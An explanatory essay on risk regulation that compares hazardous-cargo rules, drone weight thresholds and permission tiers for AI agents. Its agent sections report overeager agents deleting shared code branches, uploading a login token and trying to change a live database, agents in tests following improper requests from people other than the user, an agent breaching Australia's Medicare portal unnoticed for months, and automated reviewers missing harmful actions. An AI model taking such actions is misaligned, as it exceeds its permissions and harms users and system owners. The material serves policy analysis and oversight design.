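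He also doubted that sending the chemical around cities would help. Railway lines meet in cities, and a detour could be longer and use worse track, which might make an accident more likely. Finally, acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd in danger on a list of 125 hazardous materials that railways carried in large volumes. If its potential harm justified strict liability, strict liability would also apply to the 52 materials ranked above it.

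The main weakness of relying on negligence is that the victim has to prove what went wrong. In a 1972 case about a petrol trailer that exploded and killed a motorist, Washington's supreme court imposed strict liability partly because such explosions tend to destroy the evidence. A crash caused by driving software could pose a similar problem if the data survived but nobody could show what a careful developer would have done differently. Posner's reasoning would then support strict liability for System B, provided reasonable testing couldn't prevent its software's failures.

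### Driverless trucks with dangerous cargo

No federal rule expressly allows or bans placarded loads on driverless trucks, but the existing rules assume that a truck has a driver. For example, the driver must keep the shipping papers, which list the cargo, where police and firefighters can find them after a crash. California bars driverless vehicles from carrying placarded cargo.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes the federal hazardous-materials rules. In December 2025 it published *Hazardous Materials* (2025), an advance notice requesting comments before it proposes any rules. PHMSA asked whether automated vehicles should be barred from carrying particular hazard classes or amounts, which would be a worst-case rule. It also asked how to judge the risks of each class given what different automated systems can do, which is closer to the mixed view.

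According to the notice, the FMCSA is considering whether to restrict or prohibit hazardous materials in fully automated trucks. Most people who answered that question in 2019 supported restrictions. The firefighters' union wanted to ban any load that needs a placard, while the tank-truck industry wanted the same safety standards for automated vehicles and human drivers. In March 2026 a group of attorneys general led by Illinois asked the government to halt its plan to propose rules, according to CDLLife's *Attorneys general speak out against self-driving trucks hauling hazmat*.

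The government hasn't resolved the issue since. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy for automated vehicles creates no new obligations. The strategy lists the PHMSA notice and a separate FMCSA rule on driverless trucks that was still in development. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the department was still working on the truck rules in late October.

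There is reason to treat these loads differently when nobody is on board, because a driver who survives a crash can warn people nearby and tell firefighters what is leaking. Without a driver, the response could start later and the same spill could hurt more people. An automatic message to emergency services could replace some of this help, and the railway industry has suggested something similar for automated trains. But an empty cab also means one fewer person next to the cargo.

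Banning only driverless trucks with hazardous cargo would leave far fewer preventable deaths than banning all heavy driverless trucks. In the earlier example, the full ban left about 107 deaths a year that safer trucks would have prevented. Less than 5% of trucks in fatal crashes carry hazardous cargo, so the narrow ban would leave about five. To prevent as many deaths as it allowed, it would have to avert one disaster on the scale of the Spanish campsite about every 40 years. The narrow ban is easier to defend under Rawls's conditions for maximin because it forgoes so little benefit, but the regulator would still have to justify about five deaths a year.

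## Tool permissions as limits on what AI agents can do

An AI agent's *action scope* is everything it can change or reach through its tools, credentials and network access. It is the nearest equivalent to a truck's cargo, which an inspector can check by opening the trailer.

The AI model inside an agent only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, such as a search of an inbox, separate software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then produces another request or a final answer. That software can also refuse a request or hold it until a person approves it, so a company can limit an agent without retraining the model or predicting what it will try.

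Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle its email. If the agent can only search the inbox and write drafts, its worst mistake is a bad draft that an employee might send. If the shop adds a tool that pays suppliers from an account holding $60,000, the worst-case harm rises to at least $60,000, although the model hasn't changed. The worst case also depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that can reach different data on a work laptop, through the company network, than on a personal phone.

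Regulators can check an AI agent's permitted actions without waiting for accidents, just as they can check a drone's weight and cargo. But an employee can give an agent a new tool or password in a minute, so a list of its tools goes out of date much faster than a record of a drone's weight.

### Four permission tiers for an email agent

A typical set of permission tiers for the shop's agent would look like this:

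| Tier | What the email agent does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Searches the inbox, opens messages | Run freely |
| Reversible change | Drafts a reply, moves a message to another folder | Run freely and keep a log |
| Irreversible change | Sends a reply to a customer, deletes a message for good | Ask a person first |
| Money or credentials | Pays an invoice, changes a password | Ask a person first, or never run |

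A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a $400 refund. The agent finds the order and drafts an apology without asking anyone, but it must wait for the manager's approval before sending it. The shop has put refunds under "never run", so the agent prepares the details and a clerk makes the payment on the bank's website.

The shop could instead give the agent a refund tool that rejects any amount above $500. The largest single refund would then be $500, however badly the agent misread the email. Requiring a manager's approval wouldn't set a maximum, because a distracted manager might approve a $4,000 refund.

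Whether an action is reversible depends on the system as well as the tool. Deleting a message is reversible if the mail server keeps deleted messages for 30 days. If the shop shortens that period to save storage, the same tool moves up a tier even though the agent hasn't changed.

Read-only access can also be harmful. An agent that can open an inbox containing staff medical notes could later repeat them in a reply.

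Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission scheme used in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run freely. So do edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can review them with version control, which records every change. Everything else, including web requests and changes outside the folder, goes to an automatic reviewer that can block it. The scheme sorts actions by how easily someone could inspect and undo them, and has no separate class for actions that involve money.

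### Published scales for agents' actions

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale that grades each security test of an agent by the worst thing the agent did. Testers usually record only whether an attack succeeded, so a misfiled note counts the same as a leaked contract.

| Level | Definition | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | Refuses a bad request |
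| 1 | A control blocked a harmful action | Tries to delete a message, but the software stops it |
| 2 | Reversible, and affects only the user | Moves a message to the wrong folder |
| 3 | Irreversible, but affects only the user | Deletes a message for good |
| 4 | Reaches another person, an outside address or something shared | Sends a price list to a competitor |
| 5 | Expands someone's access | Gives an outsider access to a shared folder |
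| 6 | A chain of harmful actions that get worse | Sends the price list, then gives the recipient access to the folder |

Level 1 differs from the other levels because a blocked action does no harm. It still shows that the agent tried, which is evidence about probability.

Two other scales use some of the same ideas. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a score for agents at financial institutions. Each tool gets a weight of 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for a reversible change and 5 for an irreversible one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) uses three tiers. Tier 1 covers reversible changes that stay with the user, tier 2 covers sending something away or deleting it, and tier 3 covers moving money or credentials.

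The table applies all three to the email agent, supposing that it shouldn't have taken the action.

| Action | Narayanan and Nagaraj's weight | Owiredu-Ashley's level | Lia and Dipta's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a message to another folder | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Deletes a message for good | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Emails a customer | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives an outsider access to a folder | 2.5 or 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Pays an invoice | 5 | 4 | 3 |

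All three rank reversible changes below irreversible ones, but they disagree about which action to rank highest. Owiredu-Ashley ranks sharing the folder above paying the invoice, presumably because new access allows further harm later. Lia and Dipta rank the payment higher. Either ranking could be right, depending on what is in the folder and how large the invoice is.

None of these grades depends on the amount involved. A $5 refund and a $50,000 transfer get the same grade, and on Owiredu-Ashley's scale a trivial email to the wrong colleague ranks above the loss of a whole mailbox. Hazardous-materials law avoids this problem by using both type and quantity. A shop could do the same by limiting the size of a payment or the number of messages an agent can delete.

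### Why adding up harmless tools misleads

A company with hundreds of agents needs one rating for each. Narayanan and Nagaraj show how the obvious method, adding up the weights of an agent's tools, goes wrong.

In a simulation of 17 agents, a simple score adds the total weight of an agent's tools to its impact (from 1 to 10) times its autonomy (from 1 to 5). One agent indexes documents and has 60 read-only tools with a total weight of 30. Its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1, so it scores 32. This puts it above three agents that do more consequential work, including one that values collateral and scores 29.

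The simple sum measures neither worst-case harm nor expected harm. Adding a sixtieth search tool doesn't increase the worst harm the indexer can do. The indexer's expected harm would depend on how often it uses each tool and what happens when it makes a mistake.

Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool total T at 20 and give it less influence:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × T

The indexer now scores 9.2. Agents that score at least 28.5 face the strictest checks and those below 15.2 face the lightest, so the indexer is in the lightest class. The capped tool total can contribute at most 8 points, so no number of tools can lift an agent out of that class unless impact and autonomy also add to its score.

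Another problem is that the cap gives the same T to an agent with forty read-only tools and an agent with four tools that wire money. The impact score therefore has to distinguish them. The business unit that owns the agent assigns that score, subject to approval by the chief risk officer.

Human approval also lowers the formula's score a lot. An agent has an autonomy of 1 if a person must approve every action, so even with the highest impact and the most dangerous tools, it scores at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lightest class. An agent that can wire millions of dollars would face the lightest checks if a person had to approve each transfer. The Pentagon's software table is also more lenient when a person can step in, but it gives catastrophic functions the lightest treatment only if they have no effect on safety.

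### How people use their power to approve

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its service for developers, and used its Claude model to classify them. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

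Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one, though they are probably concentrated in certain jobs. The three shares also don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved, which anyone judging a tier system would most want to know.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow agents more independence.

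The same study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

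Monitoring an agent works well when its changes are reversible. If the email agent files messages in the wrong folder, the manager can stop it after the third one and move them back. But if the agent has already emailed a customer, stopping it won't undo the email.

The study covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the data to check the classifications. Some of the riskier actions may have been tests, and some agents may have had human reviewers that Anthropic couldn't see.

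Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warned that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. The high acceptance rate could also mean that most requests are sensible. A company could test whether users are paying attention by including requests they should refuse and counting how many they refuse.

### Whether agents take more care when more is at stake

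Lia and Dipta found little sign that agents become more careful as the stakes rise. They gave 16 models tasks in simulated apps, then had someone other than the user ask for a change that only the user should decide, such as a different password. If agents did become more careful, people might not need to watch them so closely.

| What the improper request would do | Share of runs in which agents did it |
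|---|---|
| Make a reversible change | 45.9% |
| Send something away or delete it | 34.0% |
| Move money or credentials | 44.8% |

These are averages over the 16 models, which varied widely. Among runs in which the agent had read the message, GPT-6 Astra acted on it in 29% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73%. The agents also had to work alone and were told never to ask for confirmation, so a real agent that could check with its user might do better. The tested agents could still have declined the request and finished the original task, and in many runs they did.

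The result matters for the choice between worst-case and expected-harm rules. If an agent is as likely to follow a bad request about $5,000 as one about a folder name, the expected harm of a request rises in proportion to its severity. Tiers based on severity would then also rank requests by expected harm, provided the different kinds of request are equally common. Rules based on severity can work badly when severe failures are much rarer than mild ones, as with a well-built airliner, but these agents did not show that pattern.

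### The argument that some actions must be impossible

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that approval and repair can't make an agent acceptable if it can cause harm that is both irreversible and intolerable. A company has to make it impossible for the agent to take any action that could cause such harm.

In one illustrative example, a company measures risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions and will accept no more than $2,500. About 0.59% of sessions contain a catastrophic action that costs at least $50,000. Even if review and repair removed every other loss, these sessions would make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there would be at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,500. In the simulation it is about $148,000, because many catastrophes cost far more than $50,000.

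The argument assumes that a reviewer can't stop the catastrophic action, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that it weakens if one can. If a reviewer stops a share q of these actions, the $148,000 falls to about (1 − q) × $148,000, which meets the limit once q reaches roughly 98%.

Few reviewers seem likely to be that good. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, which would still leave an average of about $14,800, six times the limit. When Anthropic tested the automatic reviewer in Claude Code on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. At that miss rate, the average would be about $25,000. The conclusion can therefore hold without the strict assumption.

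Whether the company needs prevention also depends on how often catastrophes happen. If they happened in 1 of every 10,000 sessions instead of 59, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions would be about $2,500, and the company could accept the agent without prevention.

A limit on the risk per session can still allow many catastrophes a year. With a million sessions a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 100 on average. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that review alone would leave about 660 a year in one version of their example. This gives a company running agents at that scale a strong reason to remove the dangerous action altogether.

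Some safeguards presented as prevention may only add another reviewer. One example is sending irreversible payments along a separate path with its own authorisation. If a clerk there approves whatever the agent has prepared, the clerk can make the same mistakes as other reviewers. Limiting the payment tool to $500, or giving the agent no payment tool, comes closer to prevention.

Prevention also has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. If the shop's agent can't send email, customers wait for a member of staff. The delay is a small loss at a furniture shop, but it could be a serious one at a poison-control service that can't answer every message in time.

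### Official guidance

Singapore has published some of the most detailed government guidance on AI agents. Its digital ministry launched a governance framework for agents at Davos in January 2026 and called it the first of its kind (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). A second version followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. This is close to the distinction between severity and probability. The shop could widen its agent's action-space by adding a payment tool, or raise its autonomy by no longer requiring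 the manager's approval.

The framework advises companies to consider the scope of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and how autonomous the agent is. The January version also listed access to sensitive data and the tolerance for error in the agent's field, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). IMDA recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, but accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent. It also advises companies to check approvers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond; a manager who approves every request within a second probably isn't reading them.

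American work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) described a possible project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. This matters for permission tiers because an agent with its own identity can have its own limits. If the email agent logs in with the owner's password, the mail server can't distinguish the two and has to allow the agent everything the owner can do. Pillsbury reported that NIST also planned sessions to hear from companies in finance, health care and education.

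The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management and human oversight.

This can rank systems very differently from permission tiers. If the shop asked its agent to read job applications and rank the candidates, the Act would generally treat the system as high-risk, although the agent needs only read access. An agent that pays suppliers could empty the shop's bank account, but paying suppliers wouldn't make it high-risk, because that use isn't on the list.

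The Act's approach covers harm that regulating by tool access would not. A person can lose a job because of an agent's bad ranking, even if the agent only read files and a human made the final decision. Regulating by tool access, however, covers mistakes outside the intended purpose, such as an agent paying the wrong account. The Act's criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk do include access to tools, as one sign of a model's capabilities.

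### Tools with no natural maximum

Tiers work best when each tool does one thing. The shop can describe the worst outcome of a refund tool with a $500 limit, but it can't do the same for a *shell*, a program that runs almost any command a computer accepts. A shell can list files, delete them or send them to another computer. A web browser is nearly as general, because an agent that can click and type can use any website its user can. IMDA notes that agents controlling a computer and browser can do far more than those limited to specific tools.

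No single tier therefore suits a shell. The lowest would allow every command, while the highest would require approval even to list files, and users would soon approve commands without reading them.

In automatic mode, Anthropic's Claude Code reviews each command separately. When a user turns this mode on, the software suspends any earlier permission that gave the agent unrestricted use of the shell. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would run without review.

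Anthropic's log of past incidents includes cases where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to an overeager model that took more initiative than the user intended. The same tools would also have done useful work, so a single permission tier for each tool would have been either too loose for these commands or too strict for the rest.

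Reviewing individual commands makes harm less likely but doesn't limit how severe it can be, because the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment, can set that limit by restricting the agent's surroundings instead of its tools. If an agent works on a copy of some files with no network connection and no passwords, the worst it can normally do is ruin the copy, whatever commands it runs.

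People don't use sandboxes for everything because they are inconvenient. Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability and that any task needing the network breaks the isolation. The shop's email agent can't work in a sealed sandbox because its job is to exchange messages with strangers.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A tier system usually checks each action separately. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay invoices under $50 without asking. If the agent misreads a list and pays 400 invoices of $45 that the shop had already settled, each payment is within the limit, but together they cost $18,000.

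A daily limit of $500 would fix this because it applies to the day's total. Similarly, under hazardous-materials rules, whether a truck needs a placard can depend on the combined weight of the drums on it.

Combinations of actions are harder to limit, because each action can be acceptable on its own. The agent might read a supplier's confidential price list, which its tier allows, and then quote from it in a reply to a customer. The manager sees a polite, accurate message and approves it without knowing where the figures came from. The shop could prevent this by blocking outgoing mail after the agent has opened a confidential file, but it would first have to label the files, and the agent would become less useful.

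Agents can also call other agents as tools. If the email agent's own tools only let it read messages, but it can send requests to a bookkeeping agent that makes payments, payments are within its action scope. A score based on the email agent's own tools would miss this. Narayanan and Nagaraj count only the tools in an agent's declared list, though they separately map which agents depend on one another.

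Statistics on single tool calls also miss such combinations. Anthropic's 0.8% figure counts irreversible actions one at a time, and the company says it can't reconstruct how customers' agents combine actions into longer sequences. The share of sessions that end in irreversible harm could be higher or lower than 0.8%.

### The Medicare breach

The shop can at least list the systems it has connected to its agent, but an agent can also get into other systems. In June, OpenAI's agent breached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

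A breach means the agent got into a system whose owner hadn't given it access. A list of the tools and permissions OpenAI had granted would therefore have understated what the agent could reach. IMDA's definition of action-space has the same gap because it depends on an agent's tools and permissions. A broader definition of action scope, which also counts whatever the agent can reach over a network, comes closer to the real limit on what the agent can do.

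Nagaraj and Lee make a similar distinction using an idea from banking. When banks estimate how much they could lose, they count part of their customers' unused credit, because customers in trouble tend to draw on it. An agent's unused permissions and connections likewise belong in an estimate of the harm it could do, since an attack or a fault can activate them.

The breach itself caused very little of the total harm from AI agents. A regulator concerned with worst cases would see it as much more serious, because the same kind of failure could expose private health information, and that exposure can't be undone. Regulators can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the minor outcome is reassuring or a warning about what could have been exposed.

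A company that classes an action as reversible is assuming that someone who can reverse it will find out in time. The Australian government didn't hear about the breach for three months, and during that time it couldn't undo any changes to its portal, check it for damage or warn anyone affected.

OpenAI could have lowered the maximum harm by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses, provided none of them led to the portal. That would also have kept the agent from looking up anything new on the web, which many agents need to do. Permission tiers can set a firm limit on harm for an agent with a few narrow tools and no open connection. For an agent with a shell, a browser and internet access, the maximum harm also depends on how well everyone else has secured their systems, which the company setting the tiers doesn't control.

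## How developers respond to category thresholds

When a few grams determine which duties apply, some manufacturers and AI companies will design their products to fall on the lenient side of the category threshold, so the rule will cover fewer systems than its drafters expected.

### The empty band above a cliff edge

Suppose owners must register any drone of 250 grams or more, which costs each buyer K = $50 in fees and trouble. Extra weight allows a bigger battery, so each gram is worth v = $0.50 to a buyer, up to the weight the maker would have chosen without the rule. A drone x grams over the line is worth vx more than one just under it, so building it pays only if

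vx > K, or x > K / v

Here K/v is 100 grams, so nobody builds a drone between 250 and 350 grams.

| Weight the maker would have chosen | Value of the grams above 250 | Cost of registration | What the maker builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 g | None | None | 240 g |
| 300 g | $25 | $50 | 249 g |
| 340 g | $45 | $50 | 249 g |
| 400 g | $75 | $50 | 400 g |

If registration cost only $5, the band would shrink to 10 grams. If better batteries cut the value of an extra gram to $0.25, the band would widen to 200 grams with no change in the rule.

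Some thresholds impose a fixed cost on the company instead of a cost on every unit. California requires at least 1 million test miles before commercial deployment of a driverless vehicle of 10,001 pounds, but 100,000 for one of 10,000 pounds. If a test mile costs $3, the extra 900,000 miles cost a manufacturer $2.7 million. That is $2,700 per vehicle for a company that sells 1,000 of them and $27 for one that sells 100,000, so small companies have much more reason to keep their vehicles at or below 10,000 pounds.

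### How economists measure bunching

*Bunching* is an excess of products just on the lenient side of a category threshold. To measure it, economists count the products at each weight, leave out the weights near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest to estimate what manufacturers would have built without the rule.

Suppose the curve predicts 6 drone models in every 10-gram interval. The ten intervals between 250 and 350 grams should then hold 60 models, but they are empty, and the interval just under 250 grams holds 66 models instead of 6. The excess of 60 is ten times the predicted 6, so makers avoided a band ten intervals wide, or 100 grams. If a gram is worth $0.50, the rule costs each buyer about $50, including any trouble not reflected in official fees.

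Products can cluster near a threshold for reasons other than regulation. Manufacturers like round numbers, for example, and 250 grams is one. Economists therefore compare places or years in which the same product faced different thresholds, and check whether the cluster moves with the threshold.

### DJI's drones and the moving threshold

DJI launched the Mavic Mini drone in October 2019 at 249 grams, one gram below the regulatory threshold in the United States and many other countries. In Japan, where the threshold was 200 grams, it sold a 199-gram version.

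According to South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*, a DJI representative confirmed that the company had made a lighter Mavic Mini to fit Japan's regulations. It was the same size as the standard version but had a smaller battery and could fly for 18 minutes instead of 30. DJI evidently expected that Japanese buyers would rather have a shorter flight time than deal with the rules for heavier drones.

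DJI says it builds drones under 250 grams for safety. It says that a lighter drone does less damage if it falls, and that regulators in many countries regard drones of this weight as virtually harmless. It also calls the 250-gram limit very conservative.

The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini was designed for safety, DJI says* agrees that smaller drones are safer but doubts that safety was DJI's only reason for choosing 249 grams. If that weight was safe enough elsewhere, DJI had no safety reason to build a 199-gram version for Japan. DJI's FAQ page said the lighter drone let Japanese users fly immediately without registering.

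Whatever the motive, the Japanese drone was less dangerous because, by the FAA task force's formula, it would carry about 36% less energy in a fall.

#### Japan lowers its line

Japan exempted drones under 200 grams on the assumption that people would fly them mainly indoors. Then drones appeared that weighed less than 200 grams but could fly far, stay up for a long time and cope with fairly high winds. One of them, the 199-gram Mavic Mini, sold very well. The government decided to lower the limit to 100 grams, according to DroneXL, which cited the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, and the new limit took effect in June 2022. A drone built to fit under the old limit then had to meet the same rules as much heavier ones.

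A falling 199-gram drone hits someone just as hard as it did before, so the worst-case harm had not increased. Exposure had increased because more people were flying these drones outdoors and over longer distances. Weight had been a proxy for where people flew until batteries and motors improved.

#### A drone that may weigh 254 grams

In September 2025 DJI released the Mini 5 Pro with a stated weight of "approximately 249.9 g ± 4 g". DroneDJ's *Does DJI Mini 5 Pro drone actually weigh under 250 grams?* noted that this was the first Mini that DJI admitted might weigh more than 250 g. DJI attributed the variation to normal manufacturing tolerances.

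For *Is the DJI Mini 5 Pro really a legal nightmare?*, TechRadar asked regulators in five jurisdictions how they would treat the drone. Australia's aviation authority later gave its answer to DroneXL (2025).

| Regulator | Answer | What changes above the line |
|---|---|---|
| FAA (US) | No tolerance. The limit is 0.55 pounds, or 249.48 grams | Recreational pilots must register, and the drone can't fly over people in Category 1 |
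| Transport Canada | No tolerance | Owners must register and hold a pilot certificate. Flying within 30 metres of bystanders requires an advanced one |
| Civil Aviation Authority (UK) | No tolerance, even if the drone has a sticker for the lightest class | The drone loses its lightest-class status, which mattered less from January 2026 |
| EASA (EU) | Reportedly a 3% tolerance, or up to about 257 grams | Pilots must take online training and an exam |
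| CASA (Australia) | Not a micro drone | Commercial pilots have less freedom near controlled airports, but hobbyists need no registration at any weight |

Even a drone that weighs exactly the advertised 249.9 grams is 0.4 grams too heavy under the FAA's figure. Many actually weighed 252 or 253 grams. DroneXL reported that about 3 grams of this came from a speaker that plays a startup jingle.

DJI spent years reducing weight to keep drones under 250 grams, and it may have given up that advantage because crossing the line no longer mattered much in some of its markets. In the EU, a drone in the next class up can still fly near uninvolved people, and Britain was about to adopt a similar rule. Registration in Europe didn't depend on the 250-gram line either. EASA's *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?* explains that the operator of a 249-gram drone has to register because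 it has a camera and isn't a toy. The line still mattered a great deal in Canada, and pilots there had more reason to be annoyed.

The European tolerance would avoid penalising owners for small variations in manufacturing, but the rules would still change abruptly at a set weight. If inspectors accept anything up to 257 grams, a maker who can control weight precisely can aim for 257.

#### Britain's 100-gram rule

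On 1 January 2026, Britain lowered the weight at which drone pilots need a Flyer ID from 250 grams to 100 grams, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Pilots get the ID by passing a free online theory test. The authority's current registration table sorts drones by weight and by whether they have a camera.

| Weight | Flyer ID for the pilot | Operator ID for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 250 g or more | Required | Required |
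| 100 g to 250 g, with a camera | Required | Required |
| 100 g to 250 g, without a camera | Required | Optional |
| Under 100 g | Recommended | Optional |

The new 100-gram threshold covers nearly every camera drone on the market, including the 125-gram HoverAir X1, according to DroneXL (2025). A maker could respond with a 99-gram camera drone, but the battery would have to be tiny, and the buyer would avoid only some paperwork and a test that is valid for five years. In the formula, K is small and v is large, so the empty band above 100 grams should be narrow.

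### Cars that gained weight to meet a fuel rule

Drone rules push weight down because lighter drones face fewer duties, but Japan's fuel economy rules pushed car weight up because the government set easier targets for heavier weight categories. For example, cars under 1,100 kilograms might have to travel 20 kilometres per litre and heavier cars only 18. A carmaker with a 1,080-kilogram car that manages 18.5 could then comply by redesigning the engine or by adding 20 kilograms to move the car into the heavier category.

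In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) applied the bunching method to the weights of cars sold in Japan. They found clusters just above the weights at which fuel-economy targets became easier, and estimated that the policy had led makers to add an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese vehicles.

Heavier cars burn more fuel, which worked against the purpose of the rule, and they are more dangerous to everyone else on the road. The economists' back-of-the-envelope estimate of the safety loss is around $1 billion a year, based on earlier estimates of how vehicle weight affects deaths and on the value governments place on preventing a death. Anderson and Auffhammer's American results suggest that in a two-car crash, an extra 110 kilograms in one car raises the risk of a death in the other by roughly 8% to 10%.

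In 2009 the government began to subsidise individual car models that beat the fuel-economy target for their weight. A maker could qualify by improving a model's fuel economy, making it heavier, or both. Ito and Sallee compared models from before and after the change and used the combinations that makers chose to estimate how costly it was to adjust weight compared with fuel economy.

Evidence from other industries is less consistent. Ito and Sallee cite a 2011 study by Sneeringer and Key, which found that some farms kept fewer animals to stay below the size at which stricter federal rules began. They also cite a 2000 study by Becker and Henderson, which found that firms moved to counties with weaker air pollution rules, but found no evidence that firms shrank to qualify for an exemption. Moving may have been the cheaper way to avoid the rules.

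### Trucks just under the licence line

American drivers need a commercial licence for a truck with a weight rating of 26,001 pounds or more. U-Haul's largest rental truck is rated at 25,999 pounds, and the manufacturer Hino has sold a delivery truck rated at 25,950. Customers can drive either with an ordinary licence, provided the cargo doesn't need a placard. Manufacturers can also *derate* a truck, giving it a lower official weight limit while keeping the axles and brakes of a heavier model.

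These ratings show that companies aim for the threshold, but not how many of the trucks would otherwise have been heavier. Finding that number would require a bunching estimate like the Japanese one, with sales figures for each rating.

The weight threshold probably does little to protect people in cars. A 26,000-pound truck has 21% less kinetic energy than a 33,000-pound truck at the same speed, but in a head-on crash with a 1.8-tonne car, it changes the car's speed by 87% of the closing speed, compared with 89% for the heavier truck. The driver may matter more. Someone who rents a 25,999-pound truck to move house may never have driven anything larger than a car, whereas the driver of the heavier truck has passed a commercial test. If the threshold leads companies to buy two lighter trucks instead of one heavier truck, it slightly reduces the energy of the worst crash but could still lead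 to more crashes.

Derating has an effect only if owners respect the lower limit. Federal rules therefore use the truck's official rating or its actual loaded weight, whichever is greater. An owner who loads a derated truck to 30,000 pounds needs a driver with a commercial licence, but enforcing this requires weighing the truck.

### Chemical sites that cut or split their stocks

EPA's accident rules apply to a process that holds at least 2,500 pounds of chlorine, and suppliers commonly sell chlorine in one-ton containers that hold 2,000 pounds. A water treatment plant with one container is under the line, and a plant with two connected containers is over it. The plant could respond in several ways:

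- It could keep one container and order more often. The largest possible leak would halve, but workers would connect and disconnect containers just as often, and trucks would make more deliveries.
- It could disinfect the water with bleach, which can't drift across a town as a cloud of gas.
- It could leave the two containers next to each other, disconnect them, and describe them as two processes. The largest possible leak would hardly change, because one fire could rupture both.

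The EPA's definition of a process is meant to block the third response. Two separate vessels count as one process if they are close enough for a single release to involve both.

Many American sites have reduced their stocks of dangerous chemicals. A 2006 survey by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, found 284 sites in 47 states that had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer places. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security, which ran a separate programme to protect chemical sites from terrorists, reported that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or changed their stocks and no longer counted as high-risk.

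Neither figure measures what the thresholds caused. Some sites would have switched anyway because of costs or fear of attacks. Blue Plains, a sewage plant in Washington, D.C., replaced its chlorine with bleach within months of September 11, 2001, when the danger of an attack was a much stronger reason than paperwork. The government's total also doesn't separate sites that gave up a chemical from sites that dropped just below a threshold.

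Physically splitting a stock can increase expected harm. Under the EPA's formula, an explosion of 20,000 pounds of propane reaches about 353 metres. If the site divides the propane into two tanks of 9,999 pounds, far enough apart that one can't set off the other, each explosion reaches about 280 metres and covers 37% less land. If each tank is as likely to explode as the original was, and harm is proportional to the land affected, expected harm rises by 26% (2 × 0.63 = 1.26) even though the worst single explosion is smaller. A worst-case rule would therefore reward a split that an expected-harm rule would discourage.

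### Training compute and frontier AI

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a proxy for what a model can do, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in California's frontier AI law is 10^26.

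In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected more and more models to exceed these thresholds as companies bought more chips. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

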